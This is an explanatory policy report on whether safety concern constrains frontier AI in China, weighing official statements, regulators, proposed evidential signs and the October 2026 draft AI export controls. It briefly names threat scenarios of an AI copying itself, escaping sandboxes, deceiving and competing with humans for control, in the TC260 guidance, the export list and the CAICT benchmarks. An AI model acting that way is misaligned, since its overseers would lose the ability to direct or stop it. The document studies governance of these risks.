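# Signs that safety concern is restraining frontier AI in China

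## What would it mean for safety concern to restrain Chinese AI?

Chinese leaders say in public that artificial intelligence must stay under human control, and in 2026 the most senior of them warned of losing that control. Meanwhile, Chinese companies build some of the most capable AI models in the world and release stronger ones every few months. Both facts are undisputed, but it is much harder to tell whether the leaders' concern has any effect on what the companies build or release.

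In the summer of 2026, China's president warned about AI risk while Chinese companies continued to release new models and plan larger ones. On 17 July Xi Jinping, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must guard against loss of control. The start-up Moonshot AI timed the announcement of its model Kimi K3 to the same conference. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, that the model caused a "firestorm" among American policymakers. By 10 September Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks AI safety in China, had covered the release of GLM-5.3 by another start-up, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). That month Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, according to The Straits Times' *China plans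 AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3, both very large by current standards, have at least 2 trillion.

### A claim about what would otherwise have happened

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Since 2024, guidance from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, has included a loss-of-control scenario in which an AI gathers resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

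An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are all important suppliers of such models (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). A company that runs a model only on its own computers can add a filter or switch the model off after release. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a company that releases them has to take nearly all of its safety measures before release.

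Constraint is a change in what a developer trains, releases or spends that it would not have made without the safety concern. This is hard to establish because outsiders cannot observe what the developer would have done otherwise. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in March and publishes it in June. It might have waited even if nobody had worried about safety. It may have been short of chips, which Chinese developers need for running and testing models as well as training them, or a rival may have just published something better and the engineers wanted another round of training.

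Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes a real case of this difficulty in the DigiChina collection. She argues that two pressures discourage Chinese companies from publishing their models' weights. The first is commercial, because frontier training is expensive and a closed model earns more money. The second is safety, because an open model becomes more dangerous to release as it gets stronger. Either pressure can lead a company to keep its best model to itself, so someone who sees only that decision learns very little about which pressure caused it.

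An observer can also miss restraint that exists. A laboratory might abandon a training run out of fear and tell nobody. If a company moves researchers and chips from capability work to safety testing because of what its next model might do, that is a constraint even if the model comes out on schedule.

"Safety concern" here means concern about loss of control, or about models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It does not include the state's pressure on companies to make their chatbots avoid forbidden political topics. That pressure comes from a different concern, although Chinese uses the same word for both.

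### What officials said, and which danger they meant

Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so an official who promises AI *anquan* may have in mind runaway systems, hacked systems or politically sensitive text. The same word forms half of the term for national security. In the bilingual text of Xi's July speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), the official translators render *anquan* as "secure" in one passage, "safe" in another and "safety and security" in a third. They also reduce the statement that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* to the statement that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

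Xi said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", and later called on them to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Sheehan traces the first phrase from ethical norms that an expert committee of the science ministry issued in September 2021 to the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi launched in October 2023. Premier Li Qiang made the same point at the 2025 conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

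"Loss of control" (*shikong*) is newer. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina that the speech is Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. In January he had raised it at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general. She thinks he means AI systems that misbehave, partly because he distinguishes "inherent" from "secondary" risks, and an inherent risk would lie in the model itself. But she doubts that the speech or other policy signals show that China's leaders worry about alignment (whether a system's goals match its makers' intentions) as safety researchers abroad understand it.

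The Chinese sentence, which is built differently from the English one, means that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control. Xi was asking for safeguards to keep up with development, not for development to slow down. Elsewhere in the speech he urged countries to encourage open source and said he wanted AI to gallop "with both speed and stability". The summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), keeps the line about human control but omits the one about loss of control. This is slight evidence, since summaries have to leave things out, but the ministry evidently did not think the newer phrase was the point of the speech.

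Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's intelligence agency and secret police. On 13 September he published an article on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The first of the six major risks he listed was AI "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", as translated in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. He warned of foreign spies who use AI to collect data, and of countries that use a lead in AI to impose technology controls. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) summarizes his outlook as one of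 political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. Shorouk News, citing the news agency AFP, reported in *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر* that he did not address existential risk or any need to slow AI down.

So the dangers in these accounts of Chen's article come mostly from people, and often from foreigners. This makes it harder to count the article as a sign of restraint, because a laboratory could take it as a reason to develop AI faster. If the threat is that American models can break into Chinese systems, the natural remedy is better Chinese models and chips, and Chen did call for independence in key technologies. In the English translation in *2026* (Cowhig, 2026), Chen wants China to treat AI as "a strategic industry", with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline.

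On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry jointly proposed controls on exports of advanced AI, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A Commerce Ministry spokesperson told reporters that one of the government's aims was to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The risk the spokesperson named was that non-state actors or "malicious entities" might use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, The Straits Times reported. That is misuse, in which a human still controls the AI. The draft is a little broader than that, because its list of forbidden exports includes models that are good at copying themselves and at escaping sandboxes, the sealed environments in which testers run them, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

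The Defence Ministry has used the phrase as well. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that in March the ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said weapon systems must be under human control "to avoid technological runaway". Within eight months, Chinese officials had spoken of human control in connection with AI systems that misbehave, criminals who misuse them and weapons that act without orders. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing from the phrase unless the speaker names the risk.

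### Who could hold a developer back

The Party leadership sets priorities for every other body. In July 2024 its Third Plenum, a meeting that lays down economic and social policy for about five years, called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The leadership could presumably also stop any project with a private instruction, and outsiders might never hear of it.

The CAC has the most direct control over products. Before a company can offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it must have the service assessed and register it with the CAC, a process called filing. This requirement applies at launch, well after training, and the CAC has long focused on content. Sheehan writes that the evaluations in its early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes were meant to stop the spread of material that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' rights.

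Several other bodies also influence AI policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology steers the sector through industrial policy and technical standards, and a research academy under it, CAICT, promotes companies' voluntary safety commitments. The Ministry of Commerce can ban the transfer of listed technologies abroad or require a licence for it. The government added algorithms to that list in 2020, when the first Trump administration was threatening to ban TikTok. The Ministry of Science and Technology shapes research policy and ethical norms, and shares responsibility for the export list with the Ministry of Commerce. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, influences where investment goes, including into computing centres. In 2025, one of its officials confirmed that the government had supported the founding of CnAISDA, a network that presents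 itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

In 2024, Sheehan described several parts of the Chinese state as competing to lead AI governance. When two ministries both want to be in charge of a rule, it can take a long time to appear, even if both are worried about safety.

The companies decide the rest: what to train, how much to spend on testing, when to release, and whether to publish the weights. The most important are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), and ByteDance (TikTok's parent). Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* sensibly describes them as operating under "constraints and prods from the party-state", though Beijing's bureaucrats do not fully drive or control them. They also have customers outside China, and may adopt a safeguard because a foreign buyer wants it. Z.ai, for instance, sells through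 Amazon's cloud service.

### Four levels of evidence

Outsiders can sort the signs they see into statements, written rules, cases where a rule was applied, and cases where a developer changed its plans.

A statement is the easiest of these to make, and it is decent evidence of what people believe but poor evidence of what laboratories do. It may also serve several purposes at once. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina collection that as Chinese models near the frontier, China's leaders gain an incentive to show foreign audiences that they share their concerns. Sheehan similarly says that the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks, which China signed in Britain in 2023, put no new requirements on anyone, and that signing it kept China in the international discussions. But Logogram notes that most of the warnings it collected from Chinese scientists were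 in Chinese, often in speeches to wholly Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to deceive foreigners.

A written rule requires more of officials, since they have to agree on a text and others can then hold them to it. This level is broad, covering voluntary guidance, drafts such as October's export proposal (open for comment until 15 November), and laws in force.

A rule is applied when a regulator uses its power on a particular company or model, for example by ordering a test or by refusing a filing or licence on safety grounds. This shows that the state will accept some downside, but the company may still have lost nothing if it would have passed the test anyway or never meant to export the model.

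A developer shows constraint in the sense defined above only if it changed course because of safety concern. In October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's usefulness for offensive cyber operations. If so, Moonshot did change course, but it might have done so without the safety concern, for example because the proposed export rules or a foreign customer had made the old version a liability.

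The levels don't have to be reached in order. A company can hold a model back when no rule requires it, and a regulator can enforce a rule for years without using it on a frontier laboratory. Schaefer expected in July that the most likely immediate effects of Xi's speech would be more pre-release capability testing and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. If she is right, new rules should appear within months of the speech, followed by cases in which a regulator applies them to a named model.

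## Which signs have analysts proposed, and how much would each prove?

A sign is a publicly observable fact that is more likely if safety concern constrains Chinese developers than if it does not. An outsider learns nothing from a minister's speech or a new committee if it would have happened anyway, even if it fits the idea that China is worried.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that safety concern constrains developers. Among 100 possible Chinas that look alike from outside, concern would then constrain developers in 20 and make no difference in the other 80.

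A sign might have a 60% chance of appearing if concern constrains developers and a 10% chance if it does not. It would then appear in 20 of the Chinas, 12 of them constrained, so an observer who sees it should raise her estimate to 60%. If it doesn't appear, her estimate should fall to 10%, because only 8 of the remaining 80 Chinas are constrained.

A sign with a 50% chance of appearing in a constrained China and a 40% chance in an unconstrained one is much weaker evidence. It appears in 10 of the constrained Chinas and 32 of the unconstrained ones, so seeing it raises the estimate only to 24%, and not seeing it lowers the estimate to 17%. The sign is weak because it would often appear without any constraint, even though it is nearly as likely as the 60% sign in a constrained China.

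Weak signs can add up. Suppose a sign has a 50% chance of appearing if safety concern is restraining frontier AI in China, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Five such signs would together raise the estimated probability of restraint from 20% to 43%, provided that they were independent of one another. Official statements seldom are, because once a phrase such as "under human control" has become official language, later speakers are likely to repeat it whatever they believe. Similarly, ten news stories about one delayed model count as only one sign.

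Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this and relies instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Even a Chinese government that took loss of control very seriously would probably use those familiar tools, so the absence of embedded monitors is hardly evidence of how seriously China takes that risk.

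### What makes a sign strong

A sign is strong evidence of safety concern if the developer gives up something valuable. An unworried company will readily sign a pledge, because signing takes little effort, but it has no reason to give up revenue. The sacrifice has to be larger than the company would make for good publicity. A two-week delay is small by that standard, but a six-month delay would be a very large sacrifice in an industry where rivals release stronger models every few months.

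Sacrifices by the state also count as evidence. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judge that Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. A rule that clearly slows development is therefore more surprising, and stronger evidence of safety concern, than one that does not.

October's proposed export controls are weaker evidence of safety concern because other motives could also explain them. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, and some exports would need advance registration while the final list is pending, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Officials might have written it because they feared AI-assisted hacking, but they might also have wanted to keep China's best technology at home or to have something to trade away in talks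 with Washington.

Bargaining is a serious possibility. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that in late August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV made "substantive" AI talks conditional on the United States proving that its AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. A government that makes this demand has a reason to write its own rules that it can point to, even if it expects them to change little at home.

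Outsiders also need to be able to check the sign. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and test its safeguards, which makes many Chinese models easier to check than their American rivals. A claim about an abandoned training run is much harder to verify. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, publishes results from the organisation's own testing platform. Some officials distrust foreign tests. Wang Lihong of the CAC complained in September that certain countries produce misleading reports on AI models to discredit other countries' technology, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. A result that Chinese and foreign testers both reproduce would avoid that objection.

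Lastly, the concern behind the sign has to be about severe risks. An observer who ignored this could misread what happened in China in 2023. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalled in *China's Mythos Moment*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode, that Chinese companies held up model releases for three to six months that year. They were waiting for regulators to write the rules on generative AI and grant the first approvals, which he describes as "essentially licenses at the time". Regulation clearly caused these long and costly delays, but the main worry was content. In the compliance system that grew out of those approvals, Sheehan says, companies spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on political and social content. The delays prove that the Chinese state can hold back releases when it cares enough, but they provide almost no evidence of whether it is concerned about loss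 of control.

Content rules sometimes cover severe risks too, though. A Chinese standard for AI incidents has a category called content security, which covers harmful and illegal information. Concordia AI noted in AI Safety in China that the category's examples include an AI that shares hacking or data-theft techniques. An outsider who dismissed everything Chinese regulators call "content" would miss some rules against dangerous misuse.

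A sign is also stronger evidence if someone named it before it appeared, because an analyst looking back over a year of news can nearly always find something that looks like restraint. Only a few authors have said in advance what they would look for. For the rest, an outsider has to infer the sign from what they chose to remark on.

### Signs in what companies do

Singer, Elmgren and Guest propose two signs in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article based on their 2025 paper on the origins of CnAISDA, China's AI safety network (*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). One is whether Chinese developers comply with the voluntary safety commitments they have signed. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of these commitments through an industry alliance that belongs to CAICT, the industry ministry's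 research academy. The text closely follows the commitments that AI companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul.

Whether companies keep their commitments is worth checking, since signing them took almost no effort. But some promises are also easy to keep. A company can publish a developer safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities would trigger which safeguards or a halt, with little more effort than it takes to write one. Halting a model because the framework requires it is much harder. An observer should therefore assess each promise separately and give most weight to those that are hardest to keep. The main rival explanation for a kept promise is customer demand, because a foreign bank or cloud provider may insist on safety paperwork before it buys. A broken promise is also limited evidence against a company. Singer and colleagues call compliance with the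 Seoul commitments patchy worldwide, so a Chinese company that ignores them may just be behaving like the rest of the industry.

Concordia AI has implied that a delay on safety grounds is a sign. In August, Z.ai postponed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported a Concordia researcher's remark that, as far as they knew, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. The researcher took the delay as evidence that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

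When a company publicly explains a delay on safety grounds, the explanation also advertises its model. Z.ai said its model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Customers could take this as a boast. But if a company gives no reason, outsiders cannot connect the delay to safety. The best way to resolve this is to look at what the company did during the delay. If the weights it then published refused attacks that the earlier version had carried out, or if it dropped a capability that paying users wanted, publicity would explain much less of its behaviour.

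A developer could also let some people in before others. In a staged release, some users or some forms of access come first and the rest follow after checks. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July article with the same title as the podcast episode, imagines three ways in which China might handle a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos:

- The developer publishes the weights as usual, with minimal intervention from the state.
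- Ministries get access first, then trusted companies, and finally consumers in some limited form.
- The model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and everyone else hears only rumours.

The staged path could reflect caution, or a wish to preserve an advantage in cyberattacks. According to the article, the Chinese government believes it has an edge in these attacks over almost everyone except the American National Security Agency. A government that wanted to keep that edge would also give its own ministries the model first. What the ministries and trusted companies do with their head start could help distinguish the two motives. If they spend it repairing flaws in power grids and banks before wider release, that would suggest concern about misuse.

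Disclosure is a weaker sign. Concordia AI counts how many of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any of their releases over the past year, and a column in Jewish World Review uses the count to argue that Beijing should demand more from its industry. Publication is easy to check, but it takes fairly little effort, and a company can choose tests that it expects to pass. Developers cannot do this on Concordia's own platform, because they do not choose the tests. The platform also distinguishes safeguards against misuse from safety against loss of control. Better scores would be a sign that developers had worked on safety, though some of that work might be ordinary product improvement, since a model that follows instructions reliably is safer and also sells better.

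### Signs in what the state does

A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said Chinese leaders had opened AI safety to discussion but had not made up their minds about it. If so, the earliest signs will come from committees and research institutes that are trying out ideas, possibly well before any rule restrains a company.

The other sign Singer, Elmgren and Guest propose is CnAISDA, which mainly speaks for China abroad, taking on a more domestic role. They write that this would be "even stronger evidence" that Chinese leaders are focused on frontier risks. Their reasoning is sound, because foreign diplomats are an obvious audience for an association that attends conferences, but testing Chinese models at home impresses them less. The evidence would be convincing if CnAISDA had its own staff and budget and tested models before release. However, several of its members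 already run tests, so it could claim a domestic role by putting its name on their existing work. Even a real testing body would constrain developers only if somebody acted on its results.

In June 2025, the three authors also proposed the next month's World AI Conference as a "litmus test" of CnAISDA's influence in China. They asked how seriously top leaders would engage with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. Leaders can satisfy the first criterion with a speech, so the second is the useful one for an outsider looking for evidence of constraint.

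Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* implies a related sign, the creation of a Chinese agency with the power to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through. It argues that a leader's endorsement achieves nothing without such agencies. Creating one would be evidence that China takes safety seriously, although Beijing might do so mainly to give American negotiators a counterpart.

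The simplest threshold would be a compute threshold, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A licence tied to such a threshold would constrain developers, who would need permission for their largest models, and it would be easy to check because anyone could read the number in the law. But it might not reflect safety concern, because the state has other reasons to control large training runs. Advanced chips are scarce in China, and a licence would let officials decide who gets to use them.

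Sheehan and Singer give no formal list of signs to watch for, but their article implies several, including binding standards and a working system of safety assessments. They expect China to turn version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, guidance that the standards committee TC260 released in September 2025, into binding standards and regulatory tools faster than the United States turns its own guidance into rules. They also highlight the framework's call for an "AI safety assessment system". The strongest form of assessment would be a mandatory dangerous-capability test, which would check whether a model could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons, or could evade human control. If a regulator could refuse a release because of the result, this would be closer to the 60–10 sign than to the 50–40 one.

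It matters which parts of the guidance become binding, because officials could keep turning it into standards for years without reaching the parts about loss of control. The framework covers nearly thirty risks. It recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, but the standards that officials had finalised when Sheehan and Singer wrote were about labelling AI-generated content.

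Sheehan and Singer also ask whom the framework is for. If it is mainly for foreigners, an outsider should read it as diplomacy. Both versions came with an official English translation, which suggests a foreign audience. But officials released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event when they could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the audience is primarily domestic. The same question is useful for speeches, but even a sincere warning to Chinese officials may change nothing at Chinese companies.

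Concordia AI wrote in AI Safety in China that a "key near-term indicator" would be whether and when TC260's AI safety working group, WG9, released an updated AI Safety Standards System, which is a plan of standards to be drafted. TC260 set up the group in March 2026. The first version of the plan, from January 2025, set out how to implement the original framework.

This is a weak sign of constraint, probably close to the 50–40 example. WG9's mandate includes proposing such a system, so it would probably publish one even if its members were only doing their jobs. An outsider could learn more from the contents than from the date. TC260's announced priorities for 2026 include AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and safety guardrails, but also data protection and services that imitate human companions. Concordia likewise expects a basic security standard for agents,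 according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report behind that expectation deals mostly with everyday failures, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, which any government would want to prevent.

Test results from CAICT would be more informative. In February 2026 the academy added a "frontier safety" category to its benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. Concordia said it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range and publish the results, which implies that publication would be a sign. One reason to wait for the results before giving credit is that those CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, much less than its 2024 plan. CAICT has also left companies' names out of its results, so readers cannot tell whose model failed.

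Finally, the state could stop a company from publishing a model's weights. An article in Tech Policy Press on a possible crackdown on open-weight models concludes that officials in Beijing could tolerate the danger of letting anyone download DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. That conclusion assumes officials had assessed the models. If nobody in Beijing had tested them for dangerous capabilities, allowing their release would reflect no judgement about the danger.

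An order that blocked publication would be striking, because Chinese officials have generally supported open models, but safety might not be the reason for it. ChinaTalk's July article cites a Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. If only foreigners lost access, the likelier motive would be to protect Chinese technology.

### Signs that China wants to negotiate

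*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI. MIRI first published it in April and added Xi's speech in July. The memo collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists as evidence that they want to coordinate with other countries, which is a different question from whether safety concern is restraining AI within China. It names no domestic change to watch for. Its most concrete item is Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. That agreement restrains armies, not AI companies.

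A government could mean all these statements without holding anyone back. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, whom the memo quotes, warned in 2025 of "reckless competition among countries". Someone who fears a race may want everybody to slow down together but refuse to slow down alone. The memo is therefore decent evidence that Beijing might join an agreement, but poor evidence that Chinese developers are already acting differently.

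Concordia AI's brief of 10 September carried the heading "three signals ahead of China-US talks", which links the signals to diplomacy. A signal about talks becomes a sign of constraint only when a developer has to do something because of it.

### The signs side by side

| Sign | Who proposed it | What would count as its appearance | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence above a compute threshold | Asia Society (implied, through its call for agencies that set thresholds) | A rule in force that requires approval for models above a stated number of FLOP | The state wants to allocate scarce chips |
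| Mandatory dangerous-capability tests | Sheehan and Singer (implied) | A binding test before release, with power to refuse | Content control or ordinary cybersecurity |
| Updated AI Safety Standards System | AI Safety in China (stated) | A new plan that schedules standards on loss of control or weapons misuse | Routine committee work |
| Published frontier-risk results from CAICT | AI Safety in China (implied) | Results on deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, preferably with names | CAICT wants to match foreign testers |
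| Order against publishing weights | Tech Policy Press (implied) | A regulator blocks a named model because of severe risks | Keeping technology from foreigners |
| CnAISDA's domestic role | Singer, Elmgren and Guest in AI Frontiers (stated) | Its own staff test Chinese models, and someone acts on the results | Prestige, or a counterpart for foreign talks |
| Leaders engage, and commitments follow | Singer and colleagues (stated) | Specific new duties after a speech | Diplomacy |
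| Kept safety commitments | Singer, Elmgren and Guest in AI Frontiers (stated) | A company carries out its costly promises | Demands from customers |
| Delayed or withheld model | Concordia researcher in ChinaTechNews (implied) | A delay for safety reasons, with visible changes before release | Publicity, chip shortages or commercial timing |
| Trusted users first | ChinaTalk (implied) | Defenders get access and repair flaws before wider release | Preserving the state's edge in cyberattacks |
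| Safety results published with releases | Concordia's count in Jewish World Review (implied) | More developers publish severe-risk results | Marketing, with tests chosen to flatter |
| Better scores in independent tests | Concordia AI (implied) | Newer models resist misuse and stay under control more reliably | Ordinary product improvement |
| Willingness to coordinate abroad | MIRI (stated, as a signal about cooperation) | Officials call for joint rules | Bargaining, or a wish to slow rivals |

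## Does China license AI models by the compute used to train them?

China does not license AI models by the compute used to train them. The closest measure is a proposal of 16 October 2026 to require licences for sending certain large models abroad. A company could still train the same models, and offer them to everyone in China, without that licence.

### How a compute threshold works

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and each of them counts as one floating-point operation. People usually estimate the total with a rule of thumb, in which a token is a fragment of text that the model reads in training:

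FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" is there because many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Judging by its name, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Each training token would then take about 570 billion operations, so Alibaba would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough.

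Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days, so the company would have plenty of time to apply for permission. The drawback is that compute doesn't measure what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same dangerous ability from a run below the threshold.

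China could require a domestic licence before a developer trains a model or before it releases one. With a training licence, the developer would apply, describe its precautions and wait for a decision before starting the run. With a deployment licence, it could train freely but would need approval before offering the model to the public or publishing the weights. The CAC's filing system already works a little like a deployment licence, but it doesn't depend on compute.

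The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from the United States. ChinaTalk (2026) traces it from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI to a January 2025 export rule, which Washington rescinded that May, and to California's law SB 53. The executive order applied the threshold to reporting requirements, and the export rule applied it to licences for sending model weights abroad. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* (2025) reported that a leaked draft of the export rule justified the threshold by predicting that models of this size would help non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. None of these rules required a licence to train a model.

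### Any one of three tests is enough

The Chinese proposal, Announcement 48, would amend the Commerce Ministry's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the 23 AI entries (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

One of the licence entries covers the "core technology" of large models, which includes weights, key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture designs and methods for training or running a model faster. A company might therefore need a licence to hand over its training methods even if it kept the finished model in China.

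A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on some measure of ability or use.

A model very likely needs to meet only one of the three tests to be covered, whatever data the developer used, because three detailed readings support this and only one news summary contradicts it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, whose analysis follows the control criteria in the Chinese draft, present the tests as alternatives and "important data" as a separate entry. ChinaTalk and the law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), read it the same way. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, instead described the entry as covering models trained on important data that also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. If that were right,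 a laboratory could avoid the rule by keeping such data out of its training.

The CAC broadly defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A company that trained a model on such data and offers the model as a service would need a licence to export it, even if the model is small. The draft has two exemptions. The first applies if the data was lawfully available to the public. The second, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain, applies if four conditions hold: important data made up no more than 0.1% of the data used, it did not substantially improve research capability in the field's core technologies, the company took the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its output. Neither exemption removes the licence requirement for a model that meets the size or ranking tests. The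 draft bans any export of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive class.

The ranking test is the vaguest of the three. According to ChinaTalk, the test relies on public evaluations by mainstream Chinese and foreign testers and by large industry platforms. These can rank models on overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The draft does not specify a ranking body, and the existing ones often rank models differently. Akin adds that the rank that matters is the one at the time of export, so a model could need a licence in January but not in June, because ten others had overtaken it.

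### What the tests would catch

No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the 10^26 FLOP threshold by 20 October. ChinaTalk reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2×10^25 FLOP. Outsiders have to infer such figures from what companies publish, but the true figure would have to be about five times the estimate for any of these models to reach the threshold.

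That could change fairly soon. A fivefold increase is a little over two doublings, so if the largest Chinese runs doubled in size every six months, they would reach the threshold in about 14 months. If they doubled once a year, it would take about 28 months. The actual rate is uncertain because it depends heavily on how many advanced chips Chinese companies can get.

The parameter test, by contrast, already catches Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The two tests differ so much because of mixture-of-experts designs. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on 35 trillion tokens, the training took about 2×10^25 FLOP. A successor with 10 trillion parameters, the top of the range Alibaba announced in September, would have five times as many parameters as the draft's limit. But with the same token count and active share, its training would take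 only about 8×10^25 FLOP, which is still below the compute limit.

For this reason, ChinaTalk considers parameter count a much better proxy for the Chinese frontier, but notes that developers could design models to stay just below 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai have not yet exceeded that threshold, but all of them have models near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed 2 trillion. A smaller model could also fall under the rule if it ranks well.

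The 10^26 threshold is the part of the draft that most resembles a foreign frontier-safety rule, but for now it would have no effect. Someone outside China who read only that the country had adopted such a threshold would misunderstand both its purpose and its effect.

### Registration now, licences later

Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, and they must do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. They must also register exports that they had begun but not finished by 16 October.

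The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use, or lets it pass into foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add further cases. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up. Beijing had reversed its sale to Meta.

Registering is much easier than getting a licence. A company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list. It then reports details including the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The form also covers exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests this may refer to publishing a model openly or sharing code within a corporate group. If so, the ministry will learn about some open-weight releases in advance, and could later use that information to stop one.

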